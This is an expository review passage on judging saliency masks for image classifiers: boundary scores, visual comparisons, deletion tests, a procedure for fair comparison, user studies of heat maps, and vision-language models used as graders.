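Boundary scores can be useful for a mask that covers only part of an object if precision and recall are reported separately. Suppose a dog's outline is 400 pixels long and the mask covers only its head. The mask's edge is 150 pixels long. It follows the dog's outline for 120 pixels around the ears and muzzle, then cuts across the neck for 30. Boundary recall is 120/400, or 0.30, because most of the dog lies outside the mask. Boundary precision is 120/150, or 0.80, because the mask's edge follows the dog's outline everywhere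 except at the neck. The low recall is not a fault if the classifier uses only the head.

The 30 pixels across the neck are harder to judge, because the photograph may have no visible edge there. An outline of the head would provide a reference. Moayeri and colleagues also collected outlines for 18 attributes, including object parts such as ears, beaks and wheels. The train and its tracks would require an outline of the tracks, and a deletion test would first have to show that the classifier uses them.

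## Comparing masks by eye

Stalder and colleagues ask readers to judge the masks by eye, because common scores may miss how tightly their masks fit. Their main comparison is a figure with 14 photographs from VOC-2007. It shows the masks that six methods made for the same VGG-16 classifier: their own mask network, the adapted Dabkowski–Gal network, Grad-CAM, RISE, Extremal Perturbations and iGOS++.

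### What the 14 photographs show

The masks differ most clearly in sharpness. Grad-CAM and RISE produce soft blobs. Extremal Perturbations and iGOS++ mark smaller areas, but with softer edges than the two mask networks produce. The adapted Dabkowski–Gal masks are sharp but extend past the objects' borders. Stalder and colleagues' own masks follow most objects more closely, including in photographs with several objects of the same or different classes. On some animals, they cover mainly the head. Stalder and colleagues suggest this is because most training pictures of animals show the head unobstructed.

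Readers can check the comments on sharpness and leakage against the figure, but the comment on heads explains a mask by what the classifier learned, and the figure contains no evidence about that.

Stalder and colleagues identify two of the 14 masks as inaccurate. They don't say how they chose the photographs, so the figure doesn't show how often the method fails. Even if they chose at random, two failures in 14 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 43% for the failure rate.

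### Tracks, bars and water

In three of the photographs, the mask covers something outside the object, and Stalder and colleagues reach a different verdict each time.

| Marked area outside the object | Their verdict | What the other methods mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks under a train | The classifier has learned to use tracks | All include the tracks |
| Bars under a horse | The mask is inaccurate | Four mark mainly the actual objects |
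| Water around a boat | Hard to interpret | iGOS++ marks mostly the boat, Grad-CAM only the water |

They concede that the classifier might have linked the bars with horses, and that the water might be a real cue for boats. The three verdicts differ because the other methods agree with the mask to different degrees, which is weak evidence of what the classifier used. Tracks lie directly under a train, so a blurred map centred on the wheels would cover them whether or not the classifier used them. Methods can also disagree because they are designed to find different things. A method designed to find a small sufficient region may mark only the horse's head, while Stalder and colleagues say that they also want to mark less important regions, which would include bars that matter a little.

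Evidence from VOC horses and boats suggests that the right verdict on a mask depends on the classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier that summarises local patterns of edges. The two recognised horses in the VOC-2007 test pictures about equally well, with average precisions of 81.60% and 80.45%. LRP heat maps showed that the network used the horse and its rider, while the older classifier relied on hurdles and on a copyright tag that appears in the lower left of about a fifth of the horse pictures. For boats, the network used the outline of the boat and the older classifier used the water.

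A mask over the bars would therefore be right for one of these classifiers and wrong for the other. VGG-16 may behave like either. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) gives some reason to think a classifier might rely on the bars. It describes a neural network that was trained to separate VOC horses from ImageNet pictures and gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

Besides inspecting the heat maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both classifiers on edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier classified it as a horse. They also tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still served as evidence for "boat" in the network, but the older classifier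 classified the photograph as "aeroplane".

The same kind of test would settle the question about the bars. It needs four versions of the photograph, with the horse and the bars each either visible or replaced. The scores for "horse" in this example are invented:

| | Bars visible | Bars replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Horse visible | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Horse replaced | 0.40 | 0.04 |

When the horse is absent, the bars raise the score from 0.04 to 0.40, so the classifier has linked them with horses. Removing them while the horse is visible lowers the score by only 0.02. A mask trained to leave no evidence outside should therefore include the bars, but a mask of the smallest sufficient region should not. If the bars alone scored 0.05 instead of 0.40, the classifier would not be using them in either case, and the mask would be inaccurate, as Stalder and colleagues judged it to be.

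As in any deletion test, the filler must not restore the deleted evidence, and deleting a patch of ground of the same size can serve as a control. For trains and boats, some of the test images can be real photographs. Pictures of empty tracks or open sea show what the surroundings contribute, and pictures of a train in a museum hall or a boat on a trailer show what the object contributes. The test should cover many pictures, because one horse may be easier to recognise than another.

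### What looking can establish

A viewer can see directly whether a mask fits an edge. The three faulty discs that scored almost the same on soft IoU would be easy to tell apart by eye. Boundary IoU can also separate them, but only with a human outline as the reference. A viewer can compare the mask with any edge in the photograph, even one that nobody has outlined, such as the side of a railway track.

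Looking at masks can also show what went wrong when an average score is low, which the average alone can't show. Stalder and colleagues' masks for ResNet-50 on COCO-2014 had low average scores. By looking at the masks, they noticed a stray area at the top of some pictures with people, and saw that the masks still fitted the objects well. Someone could now count how often the stray area occurs.

Żołna and colleagues checked their visual impressions against measurements. They displayed masks for seven consecutive photographs from a random place in the validation set. The masks from their baseline, trained against one fixed classifier, looked like adversarial patterns. Over the whole validation set, the baseline's masks had a total variation of 7,000, compared with 2,500 for their main method, so the untidy look extended beyond those seven pictures. They then removed the marked region from each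 picture, inpainted the gap, and ran 37 classifiers on the results. The classifiers did better on pictures edited with the baseline's masks, which means that those masks had left more of the evidence in place.

Small errors are harder to see. In a printed picture 2 cm wide, a gap of 3 pixels out of 224 is about a quarter of a millimetre. Faults can also go unnoticed because nobody expects them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 VOC classes by hand without noticing that their neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly from the padding that makes each picture square. They found this only after a program grouped similar heat maps, which made the unusual group stand out. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

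### A procedure for a fair comparison

Most of the weaknesses of a visual comparison come from the way researchers set it up. Each of these steps prevents a particular error:

1. Draw the photographs at random from the test set, state the random seed, and show every photograph drawn. This prevents researchers from choosing pictures that suit their method.
2. Decide on the number of photographs in advance, and make it large enough to catch uncommon faults. If a method fails on 10% of pictures, 14 random ones will include no failure 23% of the time, and 30 will include none 4% of the time.
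3. Use the same colour scale for every method and state how the values were rescaled. Otherwise, rescaling can make a grey mask look binary. For masks with values between 0 and 1, a plain grey scale without rescaling avoids this.
4. Show each mask both raw and thresholded, with thresholds that give every method the same area. The raw version reveals soft edges that thresholding hides. The thresholded one prevents a method from looking better only because it shows more of the object.
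5. Show the photograph with only the marked region visible, with the marked region hidden, and with the hidden region inpainted. Żołna and colleagues use all three views. A coloured overlay can hide a missing ear, which is obvious once the rest of the animal is gone. Inpainting shows whether enough of the object remains around the gap to reconstruct it.
6. Enlarge a few sections of the edge without smoothing the pixels, and choose their positions before seeing the masks. Small errors then become visible, and nobody can select the best-fitting stretch of outline.
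7. Remove the names of the methods and shuffle their order for each photograph. Otherwise, raters may favour the method they expect to win.
8. Ask several people who didn't develop any of the methods, and report how far they agree. This prevents one person's taste from deciding the result.
9. Add the photographs with the worst boundary scores for each method and label them as such. A random sample may miss the most serious failures.

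Some recent studies follow parts of this procedure. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), the maps from three competing methods show exactly as much of the picture as the new method's map. In *IECLA* (2026), which is about changing the emotion a picture conveys, 40 reviewers rated anonymous heat maps in random order. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

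Hiding the method names and checking that raters agree don't solve every problem. Anyone who has worked with Grad-CAM will recognise its round blobs without a label, although thresholding makes them harder to spot. Even 40 people can agree that a mask fits a horse well when the classifier is relying on a hurdle in the same image.

The wording of the question also matters. Raters asked "Which mask is better?" must each decide whether that means a closer fit, a tidier shape or a more faithful explanation. They can answer "Which mask follows the outline of the train more closely?" by looking at the picture, but they can't answer "Which mask shows what the classifier used?" that way.

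### What viewers want to know

A question about the classifier's reasons can mean several things. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions in two ways. A viewer may want to know why the classifier chose a label at all, or why it chose that label over another. The label may also be a narrow class, such as "husky", or a broad group, such as "dog". A map that highlights fur texture could be a good answer to "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" but a poor one to "Why a dog and not a cat?"

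The same distinction applies to the train, where tracks may help a classifier choose "train" over "bus" but would not help it tell a passenger train from a goods train. Two raters with different alternatives in mind could therefore disagree about whether the tracks belong in the mask without either being wrong. Raters need to be told that Stalder and colleagues' masks show evidence for a class without comparing it to a specific alternative.

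Elisha and colleagues tested their scheme with scores based on hiding pixels, not with viewers, but in one case they trusted the look of the maps over a score. The method that led on all four of their new scores ranked only third of five on CDROP, an older score for comparisons between classes. Because the method's maps looked focused, they took this ranking as a sign that CDROP may be flawed. That is possible, but a focused map can still mark the wrong place. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises a similar habit in research on text classifiers, where papers support a new method with a few sentences in which the highlighted words match a person's understanding.

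### Whether good-looking maps help people

User studies have tested whether saliency maps help people judge a classifier's answers. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 lay users. Each saw a photograph with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw a visual explanation. One explanation was a heat map from a salient-object detector, a program that highlights whatever stands out and has no access to the classifier. Another was a set of three similar training pictures with the predicted label.

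The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the picture to fool the classifier.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.06 | 61.67 |
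| Three similar training pictures | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, users who saw Extremal Perturbations did significantly worse than those who saw the object detector's map or no explanation.

Heat maps did help people with unaltered ImageNet photographs. After Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results to match the usual mix of easy and hard pictures, people's accuracy was 88.77% with heat maps and 84.79% with the classifier's confidence alone. But the object detector's map was one of those that helped, so at least some of the benefit can come from directing people to the main object. A mask that neatly outlines the object could help in the same way without explaining anything about the classifier.

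They also checked whether maps that fit the object better led to better decisions. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a map's IoU with the object's box and the users' accuracy was 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbations on both datasets, the correlations for all three localisation scores were between −0.12 and 0.07. These scores used boxes, so the result is weak evidence about exact outlines, but it gives no reason to expect that tighter masks help people spot errors.

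The benefit also depends on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped people understand the classifier varied widely between scenarios.

People's opinions of a map are a poor guide to how much it helps them. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 166 graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME, which highlights whole segments of a picture. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class, each with its map, then estimated how often a ResNet-50 classifier recognised that class and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

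| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two methods, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. The similar ratings for Guided Backpropagation are a reason to be cautious about visual comparisons, because Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps stay the same when the classifier's weights are random.

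Mathematical scores didn't predict usefulness well either. Guided Backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven scores that Kares and colleagues computed, including deletion. Participants who used LIME made worse accuracy estimates when the maps had better insertion scores. The share of a map inside the object's box was a better predictor, with higher values accompanying better estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. The groups were slightly smaller than planned, so the study could have missed small differences in trust.

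Several studies from 2026 still evaluate maps by asking people for their opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated 60 pairs of pictures and maps without knowing which version of the model each came from. One statement they rated was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision. Viewers can say whether they feel they understand the decision, but they can't check that understanding against the model. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports that 12 volunteers rated ten examples, giving the base model an average of 3.6 and the new model 4.5. The rating covered visual coherence, relevance to the question and the connection with the model's answer, so a map could score higher just by looking coherent.

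Other studies set a task with a correct answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps for VOC and COCO photographs with at least two different objects. They had to identify which object each map was for, without seeing the text prompt that produced it. As an attention check, they also saw a very easy map, and 98% of them passed. Identifying the object is a good visual test of whether masks are specific to a class, and it would suit the dog and cat masks of Stalder and colleagues.

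The 43 participants in *MorphoSHAP* saw a heat map and a masked picture and had to name the object. This is a preservation test with people in place of the classifier, and its results can differ from those of a test on the classifier. Participants would name a seal more easily from a mask that shows the whole animal than from one that shows only the whiskered face, even if the face is enough for the classifier.

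### Language models as judges

Recruiting raters takes time, so some researchers have a vision-language model grade the maps instead. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a model that grades heat maps from 1 to 5. The top grade goes to a map that captures the entire object with no distraction from the background. Under this rule, a correct map gets a low grade whenever the classifier relies on the background. The grades can help find such classifiers if the maps are already known to be accurate, but they can't establish that accuracy.

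*OpenVAM* (2026) instead uses GPT-4.1 to compare a written explanation of what draws attention in a picture with a reference text and give a score between 0 and 1. Since GPT-4.1 compares only the two texts, a high score doesn't show where the edge of a mask lies.

A model could still do part of the visual comparison if researchers first tested it on masks with known faults. To test how well it judges edge fit, they could give it an exact outline and copies shifted by 3, 6 and 12 pixels, in random order and without labels. If the model can't rank these correctly, they shouldn't use it to compare methods whose edges differ by a few pixels. Researchers can test human raters the same way.
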